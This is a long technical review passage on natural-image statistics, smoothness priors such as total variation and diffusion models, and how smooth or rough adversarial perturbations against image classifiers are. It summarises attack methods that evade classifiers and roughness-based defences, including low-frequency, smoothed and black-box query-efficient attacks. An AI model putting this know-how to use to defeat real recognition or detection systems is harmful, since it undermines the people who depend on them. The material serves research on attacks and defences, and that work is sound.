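Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 images at sixteen times the final resolution in each direction, then averaged every 16-by-16 block into one pixel. The averaging turned the spike at zero into a narrow peak. The differences between neighbouring pixels followed the same family of curves as in photographs, with a shape parameter $\alpha$ of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for photographs shrunk to half size. The lower value for photographs means a slightly sharper peak and heavier tails.

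Pitkow (2010) explains in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* that the averaging is essential to this match. He solved the model exactly for small numbers of points and found that differences between single points did not match photographs closely, but that averaging many points within each pixel improved the match. A pixel keeps the brightness of one or two large objects, however extreme, but averages many small ones towards the middle. Because the number of objects per pixel varies so much, the differences between pixels are a mixture of narrow and broad distributions, and such a mixture has heavy tails.

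In a harder test, Lee and colleagues plotted the horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrasts in two-by-two pixel blocks against one another. The lines of equal probability in such a plot are ellipses for a Gaussian image but have corners and straight sides for photographs. The simulated images reproduced most of this structure. Some corners correspond to places where the outline of one object disappears behind another. This match is better evidence for overlapping objects than the distribution of neighbour differences, which does not measure how jumps line up.

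The model can also imitate particular kinds of scene. Cluttered ellipses gave a power spectrum with an exponent of about 1.8, close to that of vegetation in a collection of photographs from Bristol, and squares gave about 2.3, close to that of man-made objects. But Lee and colleagues chose the shapes, size limits and brightnesses for each case and added Gaussian noise, which made a good match easier to get.

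In *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, Zoran and Weiss (2012) fitted a mixture of 200 Gaussian distributions to small square blocks of pixels from photographs, without using any information about objects. Each Gaussian describes one type of block through the correlations among its pixels. Some of the learned types were textures at different scales and contrasts. Others had almost all their variation on one side of a line, as if an edge crossed the block.

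They then showed that a simplified dead leaves model predicts both types. A coin toss decides whether a block is "flat" or contains an edge. A flat block is a texture with random contrast and average brightness. An edge block is two independent flat blocks joined along a straight line at a random angle and position. Once the contrasts and the line are fixed, the pixels follow a Gaussian distribution, so the model as a whole is a mixture of Gaussians. Pixels on opposite sides of the line are uncorrelated, so each basic pattern of variation is confined to one side, as in the learned types.

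The match is more qualitative than quantitative. Adding edges to the texture improved the simplified model by about 0.1 bits per pixel, making it as good as a learned mixture of 32 Gaussians but significantly worse than the one with 200. The texture was learned from photographs, so the model explains only the edges. Zoran and Weiss suggest that richer textures or more varied edges could close the gap.

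Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that overlapping objects are the cause. Pitkow notes that the cratered surface of the moon looks much like a dead leaves image, because new craters erase parts of older ones and small craters are much more common than large ones.

### The dispute over the power spectrum

The power spectrum of photographs falls roughly as one over frequency squared, and researchers have disagreed about why. In 1997 Ruderman attributed this to the sizes of objects, because an image made of independent regions has such a spectrum if their sizes follow a power law. An older explanation is that photographs contain sharp edges, whose power spectrum also falls as one over frequency squared.

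Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001), in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, defended the role of edges against a counterexample. They considered a single region of uniform brightness. Its power, averaged over all directions, is constant at wavelengths much longer than the region and falls as $1/k^3$ with frequency $k$ at wavelengths much shorter than it. At each frequency, the slope for the whole image is a weighted average of the slopes for its regions. Many different size distributions can therefore give exponents between 1.5 and 3, with an average near 2, as they report for photographs. Ruderman and Balboa's group exchanged letters about this in 2002.

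Millane, Alzaidi and Hsiao (2003), in *Scaling and Power Spectra of Natural Images*, used simulations to try to separate the effects of sharp edges and a power-law distribution of sizes. With sharp-edged discs, the spectrum's exponent was about 2.8 whichever power law the disc sizes followed. An exponential distribution of sizes gave about the same exponent, but made the straight part of the spectrum slightly shorter. Softening the discs' edges raised the exponent to between 4.0 and 4.6. They concluded that edges are necessary for the observed behaviour, while a power law of sizes only extends the range of frequencies over which it holds.

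Their simulation was a fairly weak test of Ruderman's explanation, however. The radii ranged only from 10 to 50 pixels, and the fit covered wavelengths up to about 20 pixels, the diameter of the smallest disc. At those wavelengths, nearly every disc was in or near the range where its power falls as $1/k^3$, so the mix of sizes could make little difference to the fit. Lee and colleagues used discs whose largest radius was 16,384 times the smallest and got an exponent of 1.84, close to the 1.81 they found in the van Hateren photographs over distances of 2 to 32 pixels.

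The two explanations are compatible. Edges determine how quickly a single region's power falls with frequency, and the wide variation in region size keeps the exponent near 2 across a broad range of frequencies.

### Texture and other omissions

The discs of the basic model have no texture or shading, so the model matches the 2015 description of flat areas with jumps between them, but not the 2016 statement that colour changes gradually within each area. The model also leaves out shadows and any relation between neighbouring objects, such as the similar colours of two trees in a wood.

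*VibrantLeaves* (Achddou, Gousseau and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these simplifications matter. It compared the steepness of local brightness changes in generated images and in photographs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Flat discs scored 0.286 because they produced far too many places with no change. A new generator with textures, irregular shapes and lens blur scored 0.006, better than scenes from a realistic video game (0.015).

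Texture may not account for all of the improvement, since the new generator changed three things at once. An older set of textured dead leaves scored 0.228, only a little better than flat discs, so the type of texture evidently matters. Achddou and colleagues combined repeating patterns, like brickwork or zebra stripes, with irregular fine grain, like sand or grass.

They also trained neural networks to enlarge low-resolution images. Networks trained only on flat discs tended to produce false, staircase-like steps and failed to restore fine lines. Networks trained on the new images largely avoided both faults.

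Texture also makes colour a poorer guide to which pixels belong to the same object. *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025) derives the best possible method for dividing up to about ten pixels among objects, given full knowledge of how the image was generated. In tests on 108 sets of generated images, a version that used only pixel values became less accurate as the texture grew stronger. The full method, which also used the pixels' positions and the known distribution of object shapes and sizes, was consistently better. A defender who judges smoothness from pixel values alone lacks this additional information.

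Photographs look roughly Gaussian once each pixel value is divided by the contrast of its surroundings, but dead leaves images do not, according to Pitkow. Boundaries between objects therefore can't explain this property. Pitkow suggests adding lighting that varies across each object to the model, among other refinements.

### What the camera adds

A lens spreads the light from each point of the scene over a small spot, which turns a sharp boundary into a short, gradual transition. The spot is larger for objects nearer or further than the distance in focus, so a blurred background can be much smoother than the same background in focus. Achddou and colleagues imitated this by dividing their images into three depth layers and blurring the front and back ones.

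A typical sensor records only green light at half of its pixels, only red at a quarter and only blue at a quarter, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished file are estimated from nearby measurements. The simplest method fills in a missing red value with the average of the red values on either side. If those two values differ by 20, averaging replaces one jump of 20 with two of 10. Cameras generally use more elaborate methods designed to preserve edges, but these also rely on neighbouring pixels being similar.

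Noise-reduction software removes sensor noise by smoothing small irregular differences between neighbouring pixels. These algorithms cannot distinguish real texture from noise, according to ISO's *Photography — Digital cameras*, an international standard for testing how well cameras reproduce texture. Phone cameras need particularly strong noise reduction because they pack many pixels into a small space, and they lose a lot of fine, low-contrast detail, according to IS&T's *Digital Camera Noise and Texture Measurements*. Grass or skin in a phone photograph may therefore be smoother than it was in the scene. Sharpening, by contrast, exaggerates differences at edges.

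In *Dead leaves model for measuring texture quality on a digital camera*, Cao, Guichard and Hornung (2010) proposed photographing a printed dead leaves pattern to measure how much texture a camera preserves. The pattern's overlapping discs of many sizes contain detail at every scale, much as real texture does, and noise reduction tends to erase the smallest discs.

Saving a photograph as a JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness. The software converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. It then commonly averages the colour values over blocks of two by two pixels, so four pixels need six numbers instead of twelve. It also rounds fine patterns more heavily than coarse ones within blocks of eight by eight values. Colour therefore becomes smoother from pixel to pixel than brightness, whatever the scene. At strong compression,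 the rounding can leave visible jumps at the block borders, which adds roughness that was not in the scene.

A perturbation added to the finished file has not passed through the lens, the colour estimation or the noise reduction, so it can contain differences between neighbouring pixels that the camera would have weakened or removed. A printed pattern, such as the eyeglass frames, goes through all these steps with the rest of the scene.

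## What each smoothness penalty assumes about images

A smoothness penalty is a number that a program minimises to favour smooth images. Each penalty corresponds to an assumption about which images are likely. Under that assumption, an image $u$ with penalty $R(u)$ has probability proportional to $e^{-R(u)}$, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, up to an additive constant. The penalties in attack and defence papers can therefore be compared with the measured statistics of photographs.

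### From penalties to probabilities

The link comes from image restoration. Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, start with a recorded image $g$, which consists of an unknown clean image $u$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $u$ given $g$ is proportional to the probability of $g$ given $u$, times the probability that $u$ had before anyone saw the recording. Finding the most probable $u$ is then the same as minimising

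$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i,j}(g_{i,j}-u_{i,j})^2 + R(u).$$

The sum of squares measures disagreement with the recording, and $R(u)$ is the smoothness prior. *Restoration of images corrupted with Gaussian noise* points out that if $R(u) = k\,TV(u)$, multiplying both terms by $\sigma^2$ gives TV a weight of $k\sigma^2$. A noisier recording therefore needs more smoothing. An attacker minimises a similar sum but has no noise level to set the weight by.

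A penalty that sums a function of each neighbour difference $d$ treats the differences as independent, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and their logarithms add. The function determines the assumed distribution of each difference. $d^2$ corresponds to a Gaussian distribution and $|d|$ to a Laplace distribution. A power $|d|^\alpha$ corresponds to the type of curve Huang and Mumford fitted to photographs, in which a smaller $\alpha$ means heavier tails.

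*Fast Image Deconvolution using Hyper-Laplacian Priors* (Krishnan and Fergus) reports that photographs usually have an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8. *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images* (Simoncelli, 2005) gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for wavelet coefficients, which measure local contrast at several scales. Huang and Mumford's 0.55 lies within both ranges. TV therefore assumes fewer large jumps than photographs contain, and a squared penalty assumes almost none.

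The correspondence is exact only along a single row of pixels. In a two-by-two block, going right and then down gives the same total change as going down and then right, so any three of the four differences between neighbouring pixels determine the fourth, and the four can't all be independent.

### A jump, a ramp and a speck

Suppose that brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row, either in a single jump or in ten equal steps.

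| Penalty on each difference | Matching distribution | One jump of 1 | Ten steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Gaussian | 1 | 0.1 |
| Absolute value (TV) | Laplace | 1 | 1 |
| Square root (power 0.5) | Heavier tails | 1 | 3.2 |

In general, $n$ equal steps have a total penalty of $n^{1-\alpha}$. If each penalty has a weight of 1, the squared penalty makes the ramp about 2.5 times as probable as the jump ($e^{0.9}$), and the power 0.5 makes the jump nearly 9 times as probable as the ramp ($e^{2.2}$). TV makes them equally probable. The power that fits photographs best favours abrupt change. The squared penalty, which fits photographs worst, gives the lowest penalty to the gradual change in Sharif and colleagues' description.

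A power below 1 does not always favour sharp photographs over blurred ones. A row of zeros with a single pixel at 1, like a speck of texture, contains two differences of 1, so all three penalties give it a value of 2. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours blurs the speck into three pixels at one third, with a difference of one third at each end. Its value falls to 0.2 under the squared penalty, 0.7 under TV and 1.2 under the power 0.5. The same blur turns the jump into three steps of one third and raises its value under the power 0.5 from 1 to 1.7.

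Real photographs contain both edges and specks, and the specks affect the penalty more. In *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms*, Levin, Weiss and colleagues blurred a photograph and compared the penalties of the two versions, using an exponent of 0.5. The sharp version had the lower penalty in only 3% of 15×15-pixel windows, 1% of 25×25 windows and none of the 45×45 windows. The windows where its penalty was lower were near strong edges. They used one photograph, but they also calculated that blurring lowers the average penalty even for a signal drawn from the prior itself. So choosing a better exponent doesn't protect texture from a program that minimises the penalty.

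### Total variation in denoising

Before TV, a common choice was the squared penalty, which adds up the squared slope of the brightness and so penalises sharp edges heavily. If brightness rises evenly by 1 over a distance $w$, the penalty is $1/w$, which grows without limit as the rise becomes a jump. Chambolle and colleagues describe attempts in the 1980s to solve this by marking the edges explicitly and adding a penalty for each mark. Those methods preserved edges, but there was generally no way to know whether a program had found the best solution.

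Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed total variation (TV) for denoising in 1992. TV allows jumps and is convex, so a solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. The advantage of convexity largely disappears in an attack on a neural network, because the network's output is not a convex function of the pixels.

Chambolle and colleagues work out what a total variation (TV) penalty does to a single edge. Their input is a row of length 1, with brightness 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. They minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the TV. For any $\lambda$ below 0.5, the result is $\lambda$ on the left and $1-\lambda$ on the right. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the edge stays sharp and in the same place, but its contrast falls from 1 to 0.8. At 0.5 or above, the row becomes a uniform grey.

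Narrow features lose more. By the same reasoning, a bright stripe of width $w$ in the middle of a dark row loses $\lambda/w$ of its brightness, because dimming it reduces two edges and changes fewer pixels from their recorded values. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a stripe covering a fifth of the row loses half its brightness, and one covering a tenth disappears. TV denoising therefore removes fine texture along with fine adversarial noise.

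Krishnan and Fergus compared penalties by recovering seven photographs they had blurred with a recorded camera shake. They measured the improvement in the ratio of signal to error, in decibels, using the best weight for each method and photograph. The average gain was 6.1 dB for the squared penalty, 8.1 for TV, 8.6 for absolute horizontal and vertical differences (power 1), and 8.9 for the power 2/3. The squared penalty left nearly twice as much squared error as the power 2/3, so its Gaussian assumption made recovery noticeably worse. The evidence for powers below 1 is weaker. An older algorithm with the same power of 2/3 gained only 8.0 dB, so the choice of algorithm made more difference than the choice between powers 1 and 2/3.

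### Mahendran and Vedaldi's exponent

The penalty that Sharif and colleagues cited has an adjustable exponent, $\beta$. Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the square root in the TV formula with the power $\beta/2$, so $\beta = 1$ gives TV and $\beta = 2$ gives the squared penalty. When they set $\beta$ to 1, their reconstructions contained isolated spikes. The network they were inverting skips some positions in the image, so its output constrains some pixels much more than others, and the penalty determines the values of the pixels in between.

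The result is a spike because TV depends on both the height of a change and the length of the boundary around it, and a spike has a very short boundary. Suppose that one pixel has to be 1 and the pixels far away are 0. A single bright pixel has a TV of about 3.4, while a cone that falls evenly to zero over a radius of 10 pixels has a TV of about 31. The squared penalty is 4 for the single pixel and only about 3.1 for the cone. Along a single row, TV is the same for a jump and a ramp, but in two dimensions it can be much lower for a sharp change around a small area than for a gradual one.

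Raising $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes but made the image look washed out, because it penalised edges more heavily. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that exponents below 1 better match the distribution of differences in photographs but make the spikes worse, so a more realistic penalty was less useful for their purpose.

Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the comparison in a longer 2016 paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. The spikes disappeared at both $\beta = 1.5$ and $\beta = 2$, with some blurring, and they kept 2 as the default. They acknowledge in a footnote that what they called the TV norm in 2015 is actually the quadratic norm when $\beta$ is 2. This further weakens the 2015 paper as a source for the claim about photographs. Its phrase about piecewise constant patches fits $\beta = 1$, but the most important penalty in its reconstructions was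 the quadratic one, which discourages the jumps between such patches.

### Separate and coupled colour channels

For colour images, Mahendran and Vedaldi computed the penalty for the red, green and blue channels separately and added the results. In *Color TV*, Blomgren and Chan (1998) proposed taking the square root of the sum of the channels' squared TVs for images with several channels. A third method couples the channels at each pixel by adding all their squared differences there before taking the square root.

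When a row of pixels changes from black to white, all three colour channels may jump at the same pixel, or red, green and blue may jump in turn at three successive pixels, so the row passes through red and yellow.

| Penalty | Jumps at the same pixel | Jumps at successive pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate TVs | 3 | 3 |
| Blomgren and Chan | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Coupled at each pixel | 1.7 | 3 |

Only coupling the colour channels at each pixel penalises the coloured fringe more heavily. This agrees better with photographs, where brightness and colour tend to change together at an object's border. Åström and Schnörr show that false colours can appear in the transition if smoothing does not preserve a colour edge well enough.

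None of the three penalties depends on the direction of each change. An edge where red, green and blue all rise by the same amount gets the same penalty as one where red and blue rise and green falls by that amount. The second kind is much rarer in photographs, since most of the variation is in brightness. An attacker who perturbs the channels in opposite directions therefore receives no larger penalty than one who perturbs them together, although the resulting colours may be very unusual.

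### Probable images and typical images

A blank image has no differences between neighbouring pixels, so it has the lowest possible penalty whatever the exponent. Levin and colleagues add that more sophisticated hand-written priors have the same property. Each of these priors makes a blank image more probable than any other single image, although blank photographs are rare.

This is because far more possible images have some texture than have none. Suppose 50,000 neighbour differences were independent draws from a Laplace distribution. Zero is the most probable value for each difference, but the sum of their absolute values, the TV, would practically always be within 2% of its average. An image with a TV near zero would be more probable than any single typical image, but there are so many typical images that it would practically never turn up. Under this model, an unusually low TV would be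 just as suspicious as an unusually high one.

Chambolle and colleagues likewise warn that in restoration the most probable image "might be very rare", even if the prior is correct. They suggest that the average of all possible clean images, weighted by probability, might make more sense, but it is much harder to compute.

A better test of a prior is to draw random images from it and look at them. Simoncelli did this for a Gaussian model with the power spectrum of photographs, by combining waves of random strength and phase. The results always look like clouds. He then tried a model whose wavelet coefficients had the heavy tails found in a real photograph. The sample had more structure than random noise but still did not look much like a photograph, because he had drawn each coefficient independently. In real photographs, large coefficients tend to occur close together, for example along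 an outline.

The penalties on neighbour differences have the same limitation. Shuffling the differences along a row of pixels and rebuilding the row from them destroys any recognisable shape but leaves the penalty unchanged, whatever the exponent. So an attacker could build a perturbation with the right power spectrum, or the right distribution of differences, that looks nothing like part of a photograph.

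### Priors learned from photographs

A diffusion model replaces the hand-written penalty with one that a neural network estimates from a collection of images. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise of various strengths to the images, and the network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, describe how this amounts to learning a prior. For a noisy image $y$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible prediction of the clean image $x$ is

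$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability distribution of noisy images. The difference between the prediction and the noisy image therefore shows which change to the pixels would increase the probability fastest. A program that uses TV gets the corresponding information by differentiating the penalty.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in that direction, adding a little fresh noise each time and gradually lowering the noise level. To restore a damaged image, it must also push the result towards agreement with the recording. Calculating the exact push would require averaging over every clean image that could lie behind the current noisy one, so existing methods use an approximation, which can bias the result. Finding the probability of an image with an ordinary diffusion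 model also takes a lot of extra computation, because the model does not output it directly. Zilberstein and colleagues trained a network that directly outputs the logarithm of the probability.

Unlike TV, a learned prior can use context. The network's prediction for a pixel depends on all three channels and a large part of the surrounding image. The network can keep a thin line that continues a fence and remove an equally strong line from a clear sky, whereas TV penalises both equally. It can also learn which colours tend to change together and how textures repeat. This is why samples from diffusion models can look like photographs when samples from Simoncelli's models do not.

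However, learning the prior does not make the most probable image realistic. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered several diffusion models towards their most probable images. The results were blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training collections contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produced images of such high probability. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their probability, and stronger blur raised it more.

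They also found a 97% correlation between an image's probability and how small its file becomes after lossless compression. The images included heavily blurred copies, which probably strengthened the correlation, but the pattern is plausible because simple images need less information to describe. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes the same pattern across ImageNet, where simple, sparse scenes have high probability and densely textured ones have low probability, with a wide spread between them. A low probability could therefore mean that an image contains an attack or that it contains dense texture, such as foliage. Karczewski and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different type of learned model in which adding a plain grey patch to an image increased the image's probability.

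A diffusion model can still restore realistic texture because it usually draws a sample instead of searching for the most probable image. Fresh noise at each step keeps the result among typical images, and the training collection determines which images are typical. Zilberstein and colleagues trained separate models on faces, cats and the more varied ImageNet photographs. A model trained only on faces can't be expected to assign a high probability to an image of a street sign.

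## Digital experiments on the smoothness of adversarial perturbations

Whether a smoothness prior can separate attacked images from clean ones depends partly on how rough adversarial perturbations are. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi assumed that the perturbations are rough but did not measure them. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) knew of no existing measure of smoothness for perturbations, so they designed three in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at spatial frequencies instead.

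### How the limit on size affects smoothness

An attacker's budget can measure the size of a perturbation $r$ in different ways. A common family is the $\ell_p$ norm,

$$\lVert r\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $i$ runs over all the values in the image. At $p=1$ the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, at $p=2$ it is the square root of the summed squares, and as $p$ grows without limit it becomes the largest single change, which is the per-pixel budget.

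The choice of $p$ determines how the attacker should spread the change across pixels. If the model's answer is twice as sensitive to one pixel as to another, the most effective small step changes the more sensitive pixel by $2^{1/(p-1)}$ times as much as the other. That is twice as much at $p=2$, four times at $p=1.5$ and about ten times at $p=1.3$. Close to $p=1$, almost the whole budget goes to the most sensitive pixels, which produces isolated specks. Under a per-pixel budget, both pixels change by the same amount.

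Duhme and colleagues based two of their measures on the idea that smoothing hardly alters a pattern that is already smooth:

$$T(r) = -\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,\lvert C_\alpha(r) - r\rvert\, d\alpha,$$

where $C_\alpha(r)$ is the pattern after smoothing of strength $\alpha$. One version blurs the pattern and the other removes its high frequencies. Their remaining measure predicts each pixel by extending the slopes at neighbouring pixels in a straight line, and scores the error. An even ramp is perfectly smooth by this measure, whereas TV counts its full height. It therefore fits the 2016 description of gradual change better than TV does.

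They attacked nine networks on four image collections: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, photographs of flowers, and German traffic signs. Five were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The other four were transformers, which divide the image into blocks and learn how the blocks relate. For every value of $p$ between 1 and 2, in steps of 0.05, they chose the attack strength that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level.

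Smoothness rose with $p$ up to about 1.4 and levelled off. Sparsity, the degree to which the change is concentrated in a few pixels, peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was therefore at $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5. It was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, where it varied more.

The researchers repeated the tests after adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The best $p$ for convolutional networks stayed near 1.3, but results for the transformers became more scattered, and one transformer's best value rose from 1.3 to 1.7. Attacks with $p$ near 1 had to alter a larger share of the pixels than before.

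These results rank the norms, but they don't show whether any of the perturbations is rougher than a photograph, because Duhme and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, separately for each network and collection. This removes the absolute level of smoothness. Their measures also depend on strength, because doubling a perturbation doubles its score. Some of the apparent gain in smoothness at higher $p$ may therefore come from attacks that need less total squared change. Duhme and colleagues did not test the per-pixel budget, which many of the older experiments used.

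### The frequencies in ordinary perturbations

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares the spectra of adversarial perturbations with those of photographs. The researchers attacked every test image in CIFAR-10 with the standard white-box method of repeated small steps, subtracted the original from each successful result, and averaged the spectra of the differences. For a normally trained network, the perturbations had about the same strength at every frequency, as random noise does. For an adversarially trained network, they were concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of the photographs.

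The spectrum gives an estimate of roughness. In random noise with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of $1.41s$. In a photograph, it is about $0.32s$, using the neighbour correlation of 0.95 calculated earlier. So the perturbations of the normally trained network were about 4.5 times as rough as a photograph of equal contrast, if such small photographs have a similar correlation. But perturbations have far less contrast than photographs. Moving every value up or down by 8 steps at random gives neighbour differences of about 11 steps, less than the 16 steps estimated for one standard deviation in a mid-grey part of a photograph.

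Some papers treated high-frequency perturbations as the general rule. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), for example, reports that both white-box and black-box attackers mainly use the high frequencies of an image. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues objected that this conclusion rested on CIFAR-10. They calculated how strongly a network's output responds to each frequency in the perturbation, and averaged the result over CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

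Only the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks responded mainly to high frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, normally trained networks responded most strongly to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the response there further. The pattern held for a different network design and for a limit on the summed squares of the perturbation. It also held when Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger photographs, which suggests that image size alone does not explain the difference between the datasets.

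They found a similar contrast when they removed frequencies from the training images. Dropping 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequency bands lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Networks that rely on coarse patterns to recognise objects are plausibly easier to mislead with such patterns.

However, a network that responds to low frequencies can still receive a rough perturbation. With a per-pixel budget, the usual attack uses only whether increasing a pixel would help or hurt, and changes every pixel by the same amount. If the response rises evenly along a row from slightly negative to slightly positive, a full step with a budget of 4/255 changes the left part of the row by −4/255 and the right part by +4/255, turning the gentle slope into a jump of 8/255. Maiya and colleagues note that this operation moves some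 low-frequency information to high frequencies. Their ImageNet result is therefore better evidence about what the networks respond to than about how rough the finished perturbations are.

*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) describes a more direct measurement on ImageNet, of the energy in each frequency band of the finished perturbations. Perturbations made against an adversarially trained network again had more low-frequency energy than those made against a normal one. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its training method and architecture as well as the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reviews the conflicting results and still treats the relationship between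 adversarial perturbations and frequency as unresolved.

The most consistent finding is that successful attacks tend to be smoother when the network has been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). A defender who combines this training with a check for roughness is therefore likely to weaken the check.

Yin and colleagues also point out that a perturbation's statistics depend on how the attacker makes it. The spectra above come from attackers who had no reason to prefer smooth patterns.

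### Attacks restricted to coarse patterns

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tested attacks that exclude fine patterns by building the perturbation from only the coarsest cosine waves. The table shows the paper's white-box results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. The attack looked for the smallest change that would cause a wrong answer. The last column converts the average squared change into steps out of 255.

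| Finest wave allowed (cycles across the image) | Values the attacker can choose | Success | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 steps |
| 13.5 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 steps |
| 6.5 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 steps |
| 3 | 147 | 56% | 3.2 steps |

The attacker could give up more than 98% of the choices and still succeed every time, but the change had to be about 1.6 times as large. With no wave finer than 13.5 cycles, neighbouring pixels in the perturbation can differ by at most about 0.8 steps on average (root mean square). If the unrestricted perturbation resembled random noise, its neighbouring pixels would differ by about 1.9 steps. Both differences are tiny compared with those between neighbouring pixels in most photographs. An attacker who knows the network completely may need so little change that roughness is weak evidence of an attack, even when the attack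 ignores smoothness.

Coarse patterns helped black-box attackers, who have to find a perturbation by trial and error. Guo and colleagues modified an attack that uses only the model's final answer to try random coarse patterns instead of random noise. The median number of queries needed to reduce the typical change to about 8 steps fell from 4,020 to 1,128. In a different attack, which aimed for a particular wrong answer and used a numerical score, the median for successful attempts fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

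*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether the improvement came merely from having fewer values to search. It compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a per-pixel budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. The low-frequency attacks were always the most effective of the four, so the choice of frequencies mattered and not just their number.

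Restricting perturbations to low frequencies helped mainly against adversarially trained networks, especially when the attacker could take only one step. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these networks were vulnerable to smooth perturbations because their training had rarely included them. Against normally trained networks, the restriction made white-box attacks less effective and did not help perturbations made for one such network work on another.

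On CIFAR-10's small images, a strict smoothness requirement weakened the attack much more than on ImageNet. Against an adversarially trained network, which already misclassified 12.9% of clean images, the unrestricted white-box attack had a success rate of 54.6%. Keeping only the coarsest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 components reduced this to 46.4%, and keeping 4 by 4 reduced it to 26.5%. ImageNet photographs are closer in size to the images that most of the attack papers discuss, so the much smaller reduction in attack success that Guo and colleagues found is more relevant to those papers. But ResNet-50 dates from before 2018, and the transformers that Duhme and colleagues included in 2026 could respond differently.

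A smooth perturbation can also be easier for people to see. At a budget of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones. This complicates the argument of Sharif and colleagues that a smooth pattern is easier to deny. Smoothness may make a visible pattern on eyeglass frames look more ordinary, but it can make a faint change to a whole photograph easier to notice.

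Some smooth patterns can fool a network without any search. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to ImageNet photographs and found that certain waves reduced a network's accuracy to below 10%, while people could still recognise the contents. These waves were large, changing each channel by about 27 steps out of 255, but waves of about 18 steps could still reduce accuracy to below 30%. Normally trained networks were sensitive to waves of almost every frequency except the very lowest.

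### Perturbations that follow the photograph

Cosine waves do not depend on the contents of the photograph, so they may put a visible ripple across a clear sky. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, required the perturbation to be smooth only where the photograph is smooth. They linked neighbouring pixels, more strongly when their colours were similar, and discouraged changes in the perturbation across strong links. The perturbation varies slowly within a wall or a sky, but it can be noisy in grass and change abruptly at the outline of an object.

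They tried two ways of doing this. The simple way smooths each step of an ordinary attack. The other builds the smoothing into the optimisation, so that the attack searches only among perturbations that are smooth in this sense. The table gives results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for Inception-v3, another convolutional network, with normal and with adversarial training. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A size of 3.00 corresponds to about 1.5 steps out of 255 per value.

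| Attack | Success, normal training | Size | Success, adversarial training | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.89 |
| Repeated steps, each smoothed | 96% | 2.10 | 69% | 7.86 |
| Optimisation | 99% | 4.91 | 95% | 6.43 |
| Optimisation with built-in smoothing | 99% | 3.00 | 75% | 6.22 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that smoothing improved the optimisation attack, which succeeded as often with a much smaller change. This is surprising, because adding a restriction can't improve the best possible solution and can only help a search that was failing to find it. The attack with plain repeated steps needed a change of size 1.80, so the original optimisation was clearly far from the best. The smooth attack needed about 1.7 times as much change as the strongest ordinary attack. It also took 205 seconds per image, against 47 for the unsmoothed optimisation.

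Both smooth attacks lost much of their success against the adversarially trained network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, smoothing instead raised the optimisation attack's success rate from 93% to 99%. The effect of smoothing evidently depends on the images and the network.

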